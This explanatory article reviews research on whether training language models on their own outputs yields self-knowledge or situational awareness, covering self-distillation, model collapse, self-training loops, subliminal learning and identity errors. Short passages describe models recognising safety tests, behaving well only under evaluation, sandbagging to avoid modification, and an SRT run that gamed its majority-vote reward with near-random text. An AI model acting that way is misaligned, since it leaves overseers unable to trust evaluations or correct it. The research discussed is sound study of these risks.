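# Does training on self-generated data produce self-models and situational awareness?

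## Self-generated training data and the meanings of a self-model

Self-generated training data is text that a language model or an earlier copy of it produced, and that developers then use to train the model further. A self-model is information inside a model that is specific to that model and that it can use to recognise, predict or describe itself. Several standard training methods depend on self-generated data, but whether they give a model any knowledge of itself is an open question. The question is difficult partly because researchers use "self-awareness", "introspection" and "situational awareness" for abilities that can occur separately. Here, words such as "know" and "recognise" describe what a model can do with information and do not imply experience.

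### From predicting text to writing it

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. To write, software picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, developers adjust the model's internal numbers so that it gives more probability to the token that came next in an enormous collection of documents, most of them written by people. The result is a base model. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes this process for a family of models whose data and intermediate versions are all public. These models were pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens.

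Nothing a model outputs during pretraining affects what it reads next. If it puts 90% on "Paris" and the document has "London", the next input is "London" all the same. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, argue that a model in this position has no incentive to track the consequences of its own output, or to tell its own text from anyone else's. (Some researchers therefore call a base model a simulator, able to continue a text in the manner of many different writers.)

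Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. It usually combines some of these methods:

- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate example answers, token by token.
- Direct preference optimization (DPO) takes pairs of answers to the same prompt and trains the model to favour the preferred answer over the rejected one.
- Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) has the model write its own answers, checks them automatically, and makes the successful ones more likely.

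All three normally train only the assistant's side of a conversation, as G. and Lindsey point out. The user's messages serve as context. This training shapes the replies of the default character, the Assistant persona.

Training text is also either on-policy, meaning that the current model produced it, or off-policy, meaning that it came from any other source. (In reinforcement learning, a "policy" is the rule by which a system chooses its actions, which here are its next tokens.) Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, apply this strictly, so that an answer from an earlier version of the model was on-policy when the developers collected it but goes stale as training continues. Text can therefore be both self-generated and off-policy. The distinction matters because a model has to continue from its own mistakes. If it makes an error in the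 third line of a proof, a flawless reference solution doesn't show it how to proceed from there.

Self-distillation trains a model to match its own outputs, usually ones that were produced with extra information or selected in some way. In one version that Song and Zheng describe, one copy of the model gets a problem along with a worked solution. A second copy gets only the problem and is trained to match the first copy's next-token probabilities.

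Olmo 3 shows how these sources mix in practice. The SFT data for its 7-billion-parameter "Think" model, which reasons at length before answering, contains about 2.27 million examples, with answers mostly from other developers' models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. For DPO, Ettinger and colleagues built 200,000 pairs, taking the preferred answer from a large Qwen 3 model and the rejected one from a very small one. Olmo learns from its own responses only in the RLVR stage, which uses roughly 100,000 prompts. Data about Olmo is even scarcer. The SFT set includes 290 "identity prompts", about one example in 7,800, and the team also filtered out answers that mention other model developers. Training data can include a lot of text written by a model and almost none about that model, or the reverse.

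The self-written part of training data is growing, though. Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, give two reasons. Expert-written data is scarce and expensive, and once a model performs about as well as the people supervising it, it learns less from their feedback. Their survey covers systems in which models generate training data, select from it and learn from the selection without human involvement. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that scaling laws, the formulas that relate a model's performance to its size and data, now include a term for the share of synthetic text in pretraining. "Synthetic" covers text from any model, however, so that share overstates how much a model wrote itself. In a clearer case, the Olmo team extended the 32-billion-parameter version's reinforcement learning from 750 steps to 2,300, and its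 score on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition rose from 72.5% to 78.1%. They stopped for lack of computing power, while performance was still climbing. Results like that give developers a reason to train models on their own attempts for longer.

### Output entropy

Some of the evidence on self-recognition comes from how uncertain a model is, and the usual measure is output entropy. For each possible next token, take its probability *p* and compute −ln *p*, the "surprise" the model would register if that token came. Entropy is the average surprise, with each token weighted by its probability:

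$$H = -\sum_v p_v \ln p_v$$

Suppose only two tokens are possible, with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3. Their surprises are about 0.36 and 1.20, so the entropy is 0.7 × 0.36 + 0.3 × 1.20, or about 0.61 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms (0.88 bits with base-2 logarithms). The entropy is 0.69 nats when the two tokens are equally likely, 0.06 when their probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01, and zero when one token is certain.

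Low entropy means that the model concentrates its probability on a few tokens, whether or not the prediction is right. It can have many causes. For example, a passage that the model has memorised, such as a famous speech, also produces low entropy, whoever wrote it.

### Five abilities under one name

The claim that a model "has a self-model" can mean at least five things, which differ in what a tester would ask and what would count as a correct answer.

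| Ability | A test question | What decides the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising one's own text | Which of these two paragraphs did you write? | A record of which model produced each paragraph |
| Predicting one's own behaviour | If someone asked you to name an animal, would your answer start with a vowel? | The model's reply when someone does ask |
| Describing one's tendencies | Do you generally prefer a sure payout or a gamble? | The model's choices across many gambles |
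| Reporting internal states | Which expert did layer 17 of your network favour for the word "cat"? | A log of the model's computation |
| Knowing one's situation | Is this a test, or is a real user writing to you? | Where the prompt came from |

The question about experts comes, slightly reworded, from Geiping (2026), *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*. In a mixture-of-experts model, many layers contain a set of small sub-networks, the "experts", and a router that sends each token to a few of them. The text doesn't directly show which experts were chosen, but anyone with access to the computation can look them up, so the question is an unusually clean test of whether a model can report on its own internal workings.

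Prediction and description are also easy to confuse. A prediction is about what the model will do with a particular prompt, or how often it will do something. A description states a general pattern, such as "I take risks". A model might be able to give one without the other.

The Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD; Laine et al., 2024) is a set of test questions that measures several of these abilities. Some questions test whether a model answers as a program or as a person with a body. In one, the model chooses whether writing thoughtful replies or relying on charm and good looks would be a more workable way for it to persuade somebody. In a self-recognition task, the model sees a text and a continuation and has to pick the one it more likely wrote. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (Comsa and Shanahan, 2025) notes that SAD also has an introspection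 category. In another part, "stages_oversight", the model has to judge whether a given text belongs to an evaluation or to real use.

That last part has a weakness that *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) attributes to direct questioning in general. Asking a model whether something looks like a test tells it that testing is the topic. A correct answer shows that the model can make the distinction when prompted, but not whether it would do so unprompted.

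Scores under the same label are not always comparable either. *AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) is a larger benchmark that reuses three SAD tasks but classifies self-recognition under "self-awareness". Its "situational awareness" score includes causal reasoning and planning how to stack coloured blocks, so a model could do well on much of it without any knowledge of what it is.

### Why one ability does not bring the others

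A model could recognise its own paragraphs by their style, as a person recognises their own handwriting, without being able to predict what it would write about. It could also have the second ability without the first. *Know Thyself?* (2025) distinguishes recognising one's own outputs from claiming an identity, and a model can learn to give its own name without being able to recognise its own work.

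A true self-description does not have to come from introspection. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, gives the example of a model that calls itself a transformer-based language model (the transformer is the standard design). The statement is accurate, but the model may have learned it in training rather than by inspecting its own architecture.

*Self-Awareness*, a proposal drafted at OpenAI in July 2022 and later released as a blog post, distinguishes self-knowledge, introspection and self-location. Self-knowledge is knowing facts about the model with a given name. Introspection is getting some of those facts by direct access instead of inferring them from training text or observation. A model self-locates when facts about the named model affect its own predictions and actions. If OracleBot fails to self-locate, it can learn that "OracleBot should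 do X" and answer questions about this correctly, but go on behaving as before.

The proposal then describes hypothetical systems that have two of the three and almost none of the other. OracleBot has read a great deal about itself, including analyses of its own internals, and has developed direct access to some of what they describe, but it cannot locate itself in its picture of the world. HelperBot, which books flights and edits documents, knows plenty about itself and acts on that knowledge. It has no access to its own internal processes because its short tasks never required it. GamerFriend can introspect and locate itself in the world but knows very little about what it is.

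Thought experiments like these show only that the combinations make sense, but there is also some experimental evidence. Geiping trained a small model with 32 experts per layer to report which one its router had ranked first. Random guessing would be right 3.1% of the time, and a table of the most common answer for each token and layer would be right 19.0% of the time. The trained model was right 62.8% of the time. On a separate test of predicting its own behaviour, it scored 39.6%, against 41.3% before the training, so learning to report its routing had not helped it predict its behaviour. The result comes from one small model, and routing is a rather remote kind of internal state. Training on another kind of self-report might carry over better.

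Li and colleagues found something similar across 18 models. Most of their 15 measures rose with a model's overall score, but two tended to fall: listing exactly which conditions in a problem the model had used to solve it, and giving consistent answers when asked ten times for a preference such as a favourite ice cream flavour. Neither measure corresponds exactly to any of the five abilities above, but the pattern is a reason not to treat a single "awareness" score as a measure of all five.

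Tests of the five abilities do not establish whether a model is conscious, because they check whether information is available to the model and gets used, not whether the model experiences anything. Li and colleagues offer awareness as a practical proxy for consciousness, partly because many researchers regard it as a prerequisite, but a model could meet that prerequisite without being conscious. *Self-Awareness* also discusses a possible route from self-awareness to consciousness and then to moral standing, and calls all of it controversial.

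### What depends on the answer

If models do acquire accurate self-models, developers could learn about a model's tendencies by asking it. Discovering through testing that a model sometimes writes insecure code can take many trials, and someone has to think of running them. A model that could describe its own tendencies might save much of that work, or reveal a problem nobody had thought to look for. The model would also have to answer honestly, which an accurate self-model doesn't guarantee.

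A model that knows its situation could also be harder to test. Nguyen and colleagues stress that safety evaluations are informative to the extent that a model responds to them as it would in real use. A model that recognises a test might behave well only during the test. It might also "sandbag", or deliberately underperform on a test of dangerous abilities, so that its developers release it or leave it unmodified.

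Self-location matters here too. Suppose a model has read in its training text that safety testers leave fake passwords in simulated offices. The test still works if the model treats this only as a fact about the AI industry, but it becomes unreliable if the model finds a password in an office and infers that it may be in such a test.

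## What a model can learn from its own outputs

Training changes a model when the training text differs from what the model already predicts. Text the model wrote itself might not differ at all, in which case the model learns nothing from it about the world or itself. Most real training loops avoid this by sampling the text in an unusual way or keeping only some of it, and what the model learns depends mostly on the sampling or filtering method.

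### Training on unselected samples

Suppose a model answers some question with A 70% of the time and with B 30% of the time. Developers sample an answer $x$ and fine-tune the model on it, which means nudging its parameters in the direction $\nabla \log p(x)$, the gradient that makes $x$ more likely. To get the average nudge, weight each answer's gradient by how often the model gives that answer:

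$$\sum_x p(x)\,\nabla \log p(x) \;=\; \sum_x p(x)\,\frac{\nabla p(x)}{p(x)} \;=\; \nabla \sum_x p(x) \;=\; \nabla 1 \;=\; 0$$

Probabilities add up to 1 whatever the parameters are, so the average nudge is zero. To check this with the numbers above, let a single parameter $z$ determine the probabilities, with $p(A) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Each sampled A nudges $z$ up by 1 − 0.7 = 0.3, and each sampled B nudges it down by 0.7. A is sampled 70% of the time and B 30%, so the average nudge is 0.7 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.7 = 0. The derivation also applies to whole essays, because $x$ can be any complete text.

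The update is zero only on average, though. Ten samples might happen to include eight As, and training on them would make A more likely. After that update, the model no longer matches the one that wrote the samples. *On-Policy Distillation*, a 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines, describes a direct test in which the company fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on the model's own unfiltered answers to a public set of chat prompts. Every practical learning rate lowered the model's score on IF-eval, a test of instruction following. The post suggests that sampling noise may be the cause, since each finite batch differs slightly from the model's distribution and the errors build up.

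Text from an earlier copy of a model is useful once the model has changed. If the earlier copy answered A 70% of the time and the current one does so 50% of the time, training on the earlier copy's answers pushes $z$ by an average of 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2, back toward the old behaviour. Thinking Machines used this while teaching Qwen3-8B the contents of internal company documents. Training on the documents alone cut its IF-eval score from 85% to 45%. When 30% of the mix was chat answers that Qwen3-8B had written beforehand, the score fell only to 79%. So a model can learn from its old text how it used to behave, but this mostly keeps its behaviour the same.

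### Model collapse

The noise matters more if developers repeat the process, training each new model on the previous one's text. Suppose each model learns exactly the proportions in ten samples from its predecessor. The share of A might go from 0.7 to 0.8, then to 0.6, with no tendency to return to 0.7. Eventually one batch contains only As or only Bs, and the missing answer can never return. The expected share of A stays the same at each step, so there is a 70% chance that A is the answer that remains. In the other 30% of cases, the final model always gives the answer that the original model gave less often.

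Rare answers disappear first. An answer with a 0.5% probability has a 61% chance of not appearing in a sample of 100.

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, call this model collapse. They fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles and then trained a series of successors, each on text generated by the one before. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the model trained on Wikipedia continued with somewhat garbled text about church architecture, while the ninth generation produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, performance declined only slightly. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of sampling noise, because the team generated text with beam search, which already selects for highly probable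 continuations.

The mathematics is simplest for a bell curve, where each generation estimates the average from $n$ samples and passes on new samples drawn around its estimate. Xu, He and Cheng (2025), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse*, treat this as a random walk whose steps shrink as the sample size grows. If the curve has a variance of 1 and $n$ is fixed, each generation adds $1/n$ to the variance of the estimate, so the total after $T$ generations is $T/n$, which grows without limit. If the sample size starts at $n$ and doubles each generation, the total never exceeds $2/n$. More generally, they prove that the walk stays bounded when the sample size grows faster than linearly, provided that the estimates are unbiased.

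Another, simpler way to prevent model collapse is to keep the original data. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) compares series of small language models that trained only on the latest synthetic text with series that added it to all the earlier data, including the real data. The models collapsed when new text replaced old text, but not when it accumulated. Training on self-generated text therefore risks collapse when the original data is discarded, but doesn't automatically cause it.

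### What selection adds

Any rule that changes the proportions in the training text gives the model something to learn. If a share $q$ of the training answers are A, the average push on $z$ is $q - 0.7$. Here are some rules applied to the same model:

| Rule | Share of A in the training text | Average push on $z$ |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every sample | 0.700 | 0 |
| Sample at temperature 0.5 | 0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²) = 0.845 | +0.145 |
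| Take the majority of three samples | 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784 | +0.084 |
| Keep 20% of As and 80% of Bs | 0.14 / (0.14 + 0.24) = 0.368 | −0.332 |

(Sampling at temperature $T$ raises every probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to add up to 1, so low temperatures favour likely answers.)

A low temperature and a majority vote can only exaggerate what the model already favours. If the model learns the new proportions and developers apply the temperature rule again, the share of A rises from 0.845 to 0.967, whether or not A is correct. The filter, however, can move the model toward B, for example if it is a program that runs the model's code and usually rejects A. In that case the program supplies the new information, which reaches the model through the self-generated text.

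The selector can also be the model itself. Models are often better at judging an answer than at writing a good one, so training a model on the answers it rates highly can make it produce them more readily. Huang and Block (2024) call this "sharpening" in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, which starts from the point that self-improvement can't create information the model lacks.

Reinforcement learning works much the same way, with the reward as the selector. If every answer gets the same reward $c$, the average gradient is $c\,\nabla 1 = 0$ again. GRPO, a common algorithm for RLVR, samples a group of answers to each problem and subtracts the group's average reward, so identical rewards cancel exactly and leave no noise either. Groups often get identical rewards. In an experiment in *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026), more than half of GRPO's batches gave no signal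 within 100 training steps.

A sampling rule can improve a model even when no one checks the answers. In *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) had models write one solution to each of about 10,000 programming problems. They then fine-tuned each model on its own solutions, right or wrong, after removing only empty answers and one-line stubs. Qwen3-30B-Instruct's score on LiveCodeBench v6, a coding benchmark, rose from 42.4% to 55.3%.

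This doesn't contradict the zero-gradient result, because the samples didn't follow the model's own probabilities. The team changed the temperature and excluded unlikely tokens. Their explanation is that in some places in code only one token is right, while in others several approaches would work. Excluding unlikely tokens removes small errors in the first case and still leaves the alternatives available in the second. Without training, the original model scored between 41.3% and 43.5% at different test-time temperatures, so the training did something that changing the temperature could not.

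*Self-Distillation Zero* (2026) reports a test in which Qwen2.5-7B criticised and revised its own attempts at Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle. After fine-tuning on all the revisions, the model solved 52.9% of puzzles on the first try, fewer than it had solved before fine-tuning. When it was fine-tuned on only the correct revisions, it solved 63.0%.

### Three self-training loops

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, used the majority vote as the reward in a reinforcement learning method called Self-Rewarded Training (SRT). Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote 32 solutions to each maths problem. SRT treated the most common final answer as correct and gave a reward of 1 to every solution that reached it. The model's average accuracy on three held-out competition sets peaked at roughly double that of the original model. With two of the three training sets, SRT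 did about as well as reinforcement learning with the true answers.

With the third, harder training set, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, even as the reward rose sharply. The model had started writing nearly random tokens followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the problem. This maximizes the SRT reward, because 32 identical answers always agree with the majority. Shafayat and colleagues could prevent the collapse by stopping training early, using a small set of problems with known answers to decide when. Taking the votes from a frozen copy of the original model also kept training stable and gave similar performance, so the model seems to have gained little from updating its votes as it improved.

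On-policy self-distillation (OPSD), the method of Zhao and colleagues, gets its information from a worked solution $y^*$, which the teacher copy sees alongside the problem $x$ and the student copy doesn't. Only the student writes an attempt, $\hat{y}$. Training then reduces the average gap between the two copies' next-token probabilities along that attempt:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{|\hat{y}|}\sum_{n} D\big(p_T(\cdot \mid x, y^*, \hat{y}_{<n})\,\big\|\,p_S(\cdot \mid x, \hat{y}_{<n})\big)\right]$$

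Here $D$ measures how much two probability distributions differ, $\hat{y}_{<n}$ is the attempt up to position $n$, and $p_T$ and $p_S$ are the teacher's and student's predictions. The teacher keeps the model's original weights throughout. If both copies had the same prompt, $D$ would start at zero for every token, so the student would learn nothing.

OPSD raised Qwen3-1.7B's average score on three mathematics competitions from 37.1% to 43.4%, while GRPO raised it to 37.7%. Qwen3-8B started at 61.8% and reached 64.8% with OPSD and 64.0% with GRPO. These averages use the best result during training for each competition, which slightly overstates OPSD's benefit. At step 100, Qwen3-4B scored 61.4%, compared with 61.2% before training.

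It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from giving the teacher the solution. In Zhao and colleagues' preferred set-up, the teacher reasons at length in Qwen3's "thinking mode", and the student doesn't. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) compares teachers that have the solution with teachers that see only the problem. It calls it "reasoning arbitrage" when a thinking teacher, without seeing the solution, improves a non-thinking student. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) mentions a finding by Ichihara and colleagues that even the solution to a different problem can help.

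OPSD can also do harm. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (Kaur, Ri et al., 2026) applied it to five models that already reason at length, and accuracy fell by up to 17% in relative terms. The trained models wrote fewer phrases that check a step, backtrack or express doubt. A likely reason is that a teacher that can see the solution rarely needs to reconsider, so it assigns little probability to phrases like "wait, let me check that". The student imitates the confidence of a copy that had more information. If this affects the student's sense of what it knows, it probably makes that sense less accurate.

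SEAL (Self-Adapting LLMs) trains a model to write its own training data. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-7B a passage and had it write "self-edits", in this case lists of the passage's implications. They fine-tuned a copy of the model on each self-edit and quizzed the copy on the passage without showing it the text. They then trained the model on the self-edits that produced the best copies, so that it would write better ones.

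Accuracy on the quiz was 33.5% after training on the passage alone, 39.7% with the model's untrained notes, and 47.0% with notes from the SEAL-trained model. Notes from the much larger GPT-4.1 gave 46.3%. On a set of visual puzzles, where a self-edit specifies how to vary the examples and which training settings to use, the success rate went from 20% to 72.5%. That test used only eight puzzles, chosen because a small model could solve them with the right settings. The main failure was that, over a series of passages, each new self-edit made the model gradually forget what it had learned from earlier ones.

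SEAL comes closer to self-knowledge than SRT or OPSD because its reward depends on how this particular model responds to training. A model might learn which kinds of notes work for it, but the lesson may be fairly generic. Over successive rounds, the notes became more detailed and split a passage into simple facts, and just asking for longer notes also helped. The quiz questions and answers came from people, so here too the selector supplied information from outside the model.

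### What text reveals about its author

Model-generated text contains some information about which model wrote it, though nothing described so far depends on this. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected 11,000 responses from each of five chatbots (ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek) and trained a classifier to identify which chatbot wrote each one. The classifier was right on 97.1% of new responses, compared with 20% for random guessing.

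Part of the signal is word choice, since shuffling the words of each response barely lowered accuracy. Accuracy also stayed above 90% after another model rephrased or translated the text, so content matters too. For example, ChatGPT's explanations tended to be long and detailed, while Claude's tended to be shorter and more direct.

Closely related models are harder to tell apart. The classifier distinguished four sizes of Qwen2.5 with 59.8% accuracy (chance is 25%). It was even less accurate at identifying which of five temperatures had produced a response, at 37.9% (chance is 20%). The recognisable traits therefore depend much more on the model than on the sampling settings.

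This shows that self-recognition is possible in principle, since the evidence is in the text, but not that a model learns it by training on its own text. The classifier of Sun and colleagues had 10,000 labelled training examples per model and could compare several authors. A model that trains on its own answers already writes in their style, and it gets the same kind of text without labels or text from other authors to compare it with.

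### Subliminal learning

Text can carry information about its author that no reader would notice. Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model can pass on a preference through lists of numbers, an effect they named subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with open models in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. They instructed a "teacher" model to love a certain animal, had it continue sequences of three-digit numbers, and discarded any output that contained anything else. They then fine-tuned a "student", which started as the same model but never saw the instruction, on 10,000 of the remaining examples and asked it about its favourite animal.

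Qwen2.5-7B mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training, and in up to 50.4% after training on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves.

Why would numbers carry a love of wolves? The theorem that Cloud and colleagues proved gives a partial answer. Suppose teacher and student start from the same parameters and the teacher then moves by a small amount $\Delta$. Its outputs on any set of inputs change by about $J\Delta$, where the matrix $J$ records how strongly each output depends on each parameter. The student now takes one gradient step of size $\eta$ to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. That step is $\eta J^\top J \Delta$, and its overlap with the teacher's own movement is

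$$\Delta \cdot \eta J^\top J \Delta = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

So the student can't move away from the teacher's change, and it moves toward that change whenever the change affects the outputs. The inputs appear only through $J$ and can be unrelated to the trait. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) analyses a simple demonstration in which a teacher network learns to recognise handwritten digits. A student learns, on images of pure noise, to copy some extra outputs of the teacher that play no part in that task. The student picks up some ability to recognise digits without training on any images of them.

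The argument requires the student and teacher to start from the same parameters. Otherwise the student would have a different $J$, and imitating the teacher's outputs could move it in any direction. The theorem also covers only a single step. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes it as a local result, which doesn't guarantee that the student keeps following the teacher over a long training run.

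In practice the effect is fragile. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) notes that shuffling the numbers within the responses or paraphrasing the data destroys the signal. Nief and colleagues found the effect only with LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains a small add-on, and only for some sizes of add-on. It disappeared when they trained all the parameters. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports the same for three models. In its experiments the effect also required an adaptive optimiser such as Adam. Plain gradient descent reached a similarly low loss without producing the effect. This seems at odds with the theorem, which is about plain gradient descent. Presumably the push that the theorem guarantees is real but often too weak to matter.

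The name in the system prompt seems to work as a trigger because it was present during training. The students trained with Qwen's standard system prompt, which identifies the model as Qwen. With an empty prompt at test time, the model that had reached 50.4% mentioned wolves only 12.9% of the time. In the cases that Nief and colleagues examined (cats and eagles), switching off the add-on at just the word "Qwen" removed most of the effect. When the team used a prompt that called the model Claude, in both training and testing, the figure rose to as much as 75.8%. The effect therefore doesn't seem to depend on the model knowing that it is Qwen and having learned that "Qwen loves wolves".

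For self-generated data, the theorem gives the zero-gradient result again, because $\Delta$ is zero when the teacher and student are identical, so there is nothing to pass on. If the teacher is an altered copy, the student can acquire the alteration and behave as if it loved wolves, but this behavior doesn't show that the student can report that it acquired the trait, or how.

### Identity leakage

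Models also pick up the wrong name from training text. A chatbot's answers sometimes mention who made it, and a second model that learns to imitate those answers may name the same maker. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) reports that Google's Gemini-Pro claimed to be Baidu's Wenxin when users asked in Chinese, and that GPT-4 sometimes identified itself as GPT-3.

The problem persists in newer models. *Just Ask* (2026) questioned 41 models and found that 11 named the wrong developer at least once. Five named OpenAI, including one from the Allen Institute for AI, the developer of Olmo. Some gave different false answers to different prompts.

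Researchers have tried to detect distillation from other companies' models by looking for cases where a model gets its own name wrong. *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (2025) uses adversarial prompts that try to get past a model's trained answer about its identity. *STEMMA* (2026) takes a similar approach and notes that models do adequately when asked directly. But a wrong name is weak evidence of deliberate copying, because the web now contains many chatbot transcripts that a developer might collect by accident.

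Whatever their source, these errors show that a model can learn a statement about identity without any check on whether it is true of that model. "I was made by OpenAI" is true when an OpenAI model writes it but false when another company's model repeats it. Self-generated data can cause the same problem when developers train a new version of a model on text from an older one. Version 4, for example, could learn to say "I am version 3."

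### Data by a model and data about it

To judge whether training could teach a model about itself, it helps to look at what the examples actually state. Take again the model that answers A 70% of the time:

| Kind of data | Example | What it states |
|---|---|---|
| Own text | The question, followed by the model's answer "B" | An answer to the question |
| Selected own text | The same answer, kept because a checker accepted it | An answer that passed the check |
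| Own text labelled by author | Two answers, with a label for the one this model wrote | Who wrote the text |
| Measurements used as labels | "How often do you answer A?", with the label "70%" | What the model does |

Only author labels and measurements provide facts about the model. The model's own text can include claims about the model, but nothing in the process ensures that they are true. Author labels come from a record of which model produced which text, and they require text from other authors for comparison. Measurements can come from the model's observed behaviour or from readings taken inside the network while it runs.

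SRT is a borderline case. The majority answer among 32 attempts measures the model's behaviour, since it is the answer the model gives most often. But SRT uses it as the answer to a maths problem. The training examples don't include questions about what the model tends to say, and the model can earn the reward without representing its own habits.

Training can also make measurements of the model's behaviour out of date, which it can't do to ordinary facts. If developers train the model on its own samples drawn at temperature 0.5 until it matches them, it answers A 84.5% of the time, and the label "70%" becomes false. Even training on the labels can change the behaviour they describe, so developers have to measure again afterwards to know whether the model's answer about its behaviour is still right.

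## Reasons to expect a self-model, reasons not to, and how to test for one

Even without labelled facts about itself, a model might develop a self-model if having one helped it do well in training. The usual argument is that a model in pretraining never encounters the effects of its own output, but a model trained on its own text does. If its output influences what it will read next, it can predict better by taking that influence into account. So the more directly a model's output feeds back into its training, the more it should learn about itself. There is a plausible objection to each step, and the weakest step is probably the inference from better prediction to a model of *itself*.

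### A predictor with no effect on its data

*Simulators*, an influential 2022 essay by the pseudonymous researcher Janus, compares a pretrained language model to the laws of physics. These laws determine how rocks and people move, but they are neither rocks nor people, and they don't favour any outcome. On this view, the model computes how a text would continue, and the characters in the text can have goals that the model doesn't have.

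Janus uses this picture to argue against seeing a language model as an agent that wants to predict text correctly. Such an agent might write repetitive text to make the next token easier to guess, but pretraining never rewards a model for the consequences of its output.

The same reasoning applies to self-knowledge. In a forum post, "I" refers to the writer, so a model needs to know about people like the writer to predict how the post continues. Knowing about its own network would help only to the extent that the network works like the writer's mind.

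One objection is that the loop already exists during generation, when even base models read their own earlier words. A model that has just written three puns can infer that a fourth is likely. However, this loop doesn't change the model's parameters, so anything the model infers about itself is lost when the conversation ends. Pretraining also didn't train it to look for such information. Still, a model could have some temporary information about itself without training on its own text.

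### From output back to training

*Predictive Minds* (Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov, 2023) starts from active inference, a neuroscience theory that a brain tries to reduce the difference between what it predicts and what it senses, either by changing its predictions or by acting to make them come true. The paper argues that language models already fit this description, except that they get little feedback from their actions. Their outputs do affect the world, because people publish them, carry out the plans in them and pass them to other software. But in 2023 developers trained a new generation only about once a year, and it learned little from the effects of the previous one.

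Kulveit and colleagues expected developers to close this gap in three ways, which they list from the loosest loop to the tightest:

- A model's text ends up on the web, and developers don't filter it out of the next model's training data.
- Developers fine-tune later versions on users' conversations with earlier ones.
- A model learns continuously from its own outputs and users' responses.

A loop is tighter, in their sense, if it takes less time, if successive versions share more of their weights, and if the interactions make up more of the training data. Successive versions must also be similar enough to "self-identify" with each other. Self-identification could easily fail on the open web, where text from an older version is mixed with text from other companies' chatbots, often without labels showing which model wrote what.

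RLVR is a very tight loop by these measures. Ettinger and colleagues report that one training step took about 1,000 seconds in a typical Olmo 3 run. Their newer software updates the weights while the model is in the middle of an answer, so several versions of the model can write parts of the same answer. RLVR mostly lacks an outside world with people who might respond in unexpected ways. Kulveit and colleagues count reinforcement learning as only a minimal version of the loop, because what the model does after its release has no effect on its training.

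### Does better prediction require a self-model?

To show why acting might help, Kulveit and colleagues imagine a person whose only sensory input comes from dozens of security cameras. The person has to work out which figure on the screens is them. Knowing their hair colour would help, but they could also wave a hand and see who waves. For a language model, knowing the hair colour corresponds to having facts about itself in its training text, and waving corresponds to producing output and seeing its effects.

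A small example shows how this could improve prediction. Suppose half the answers in a training set come from the model, which chooses A 90% of the time, and half come from people, who choose A 10% of the time. If the model can't tell the two sources apart, the best it can do is give A a probability of 50%, for an average surprise of 0.69 nats. If it can tell them apart, the average falls to 0.33 nats, so training favours learning the difference.

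But the model would reduce its loss just as much if the first half came from another chatbot with the same habits. Training rewards it for recognising that text has a common source, but whether that source is the model itself makes no difference to the loss. In chat training, the model may not need to recognise the source at all, because markers in the text show whose turn it is. This is a serious problem for the argument, which leaves out the link between the source and the model itself. That same link separates data about a model from data by it.

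*A case for LLMs as Self-predictors*, a 2026 post, gives another reason to expect self-models. A chess player who blunders and sees the opponent miss it may play the next move quickly and casually to avoid drawing attention to the mistake. This requires thinking about what the opponent thinks of the player. The post argues that post-training puts language models in a similar position, because satisfying users involves predicting what they expect of the model. It also defines an action as a kind of belief that becomes more likely to be true when the predictor believes it, such as "I grab that glass of water" for someone who can reach the glass. On this view, a good predictor that can act should learn to predict its own actions.

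The post relies mainly on one model's behaviour in safety tests and doesn't compare models that trained on their own text with models that didn't. The chess argument may also be weaker than it seems, because most users have expectations about AI assistants in general. A model could meet these expectations by knowing what people think chatbots are like, without knowing how it differs from other chatbots.

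A model can also use information about itself without learning a separate self-model. Suppose someone asks whether its answer to "What is the capital of Australia?" would start with C. The model can come up with "Canberra" and check the first letter. It doesn't need a stored fact about its habits, because the network predicting the answer is the same one that would give it. Other facts, such as its name, can come from the system prompt.

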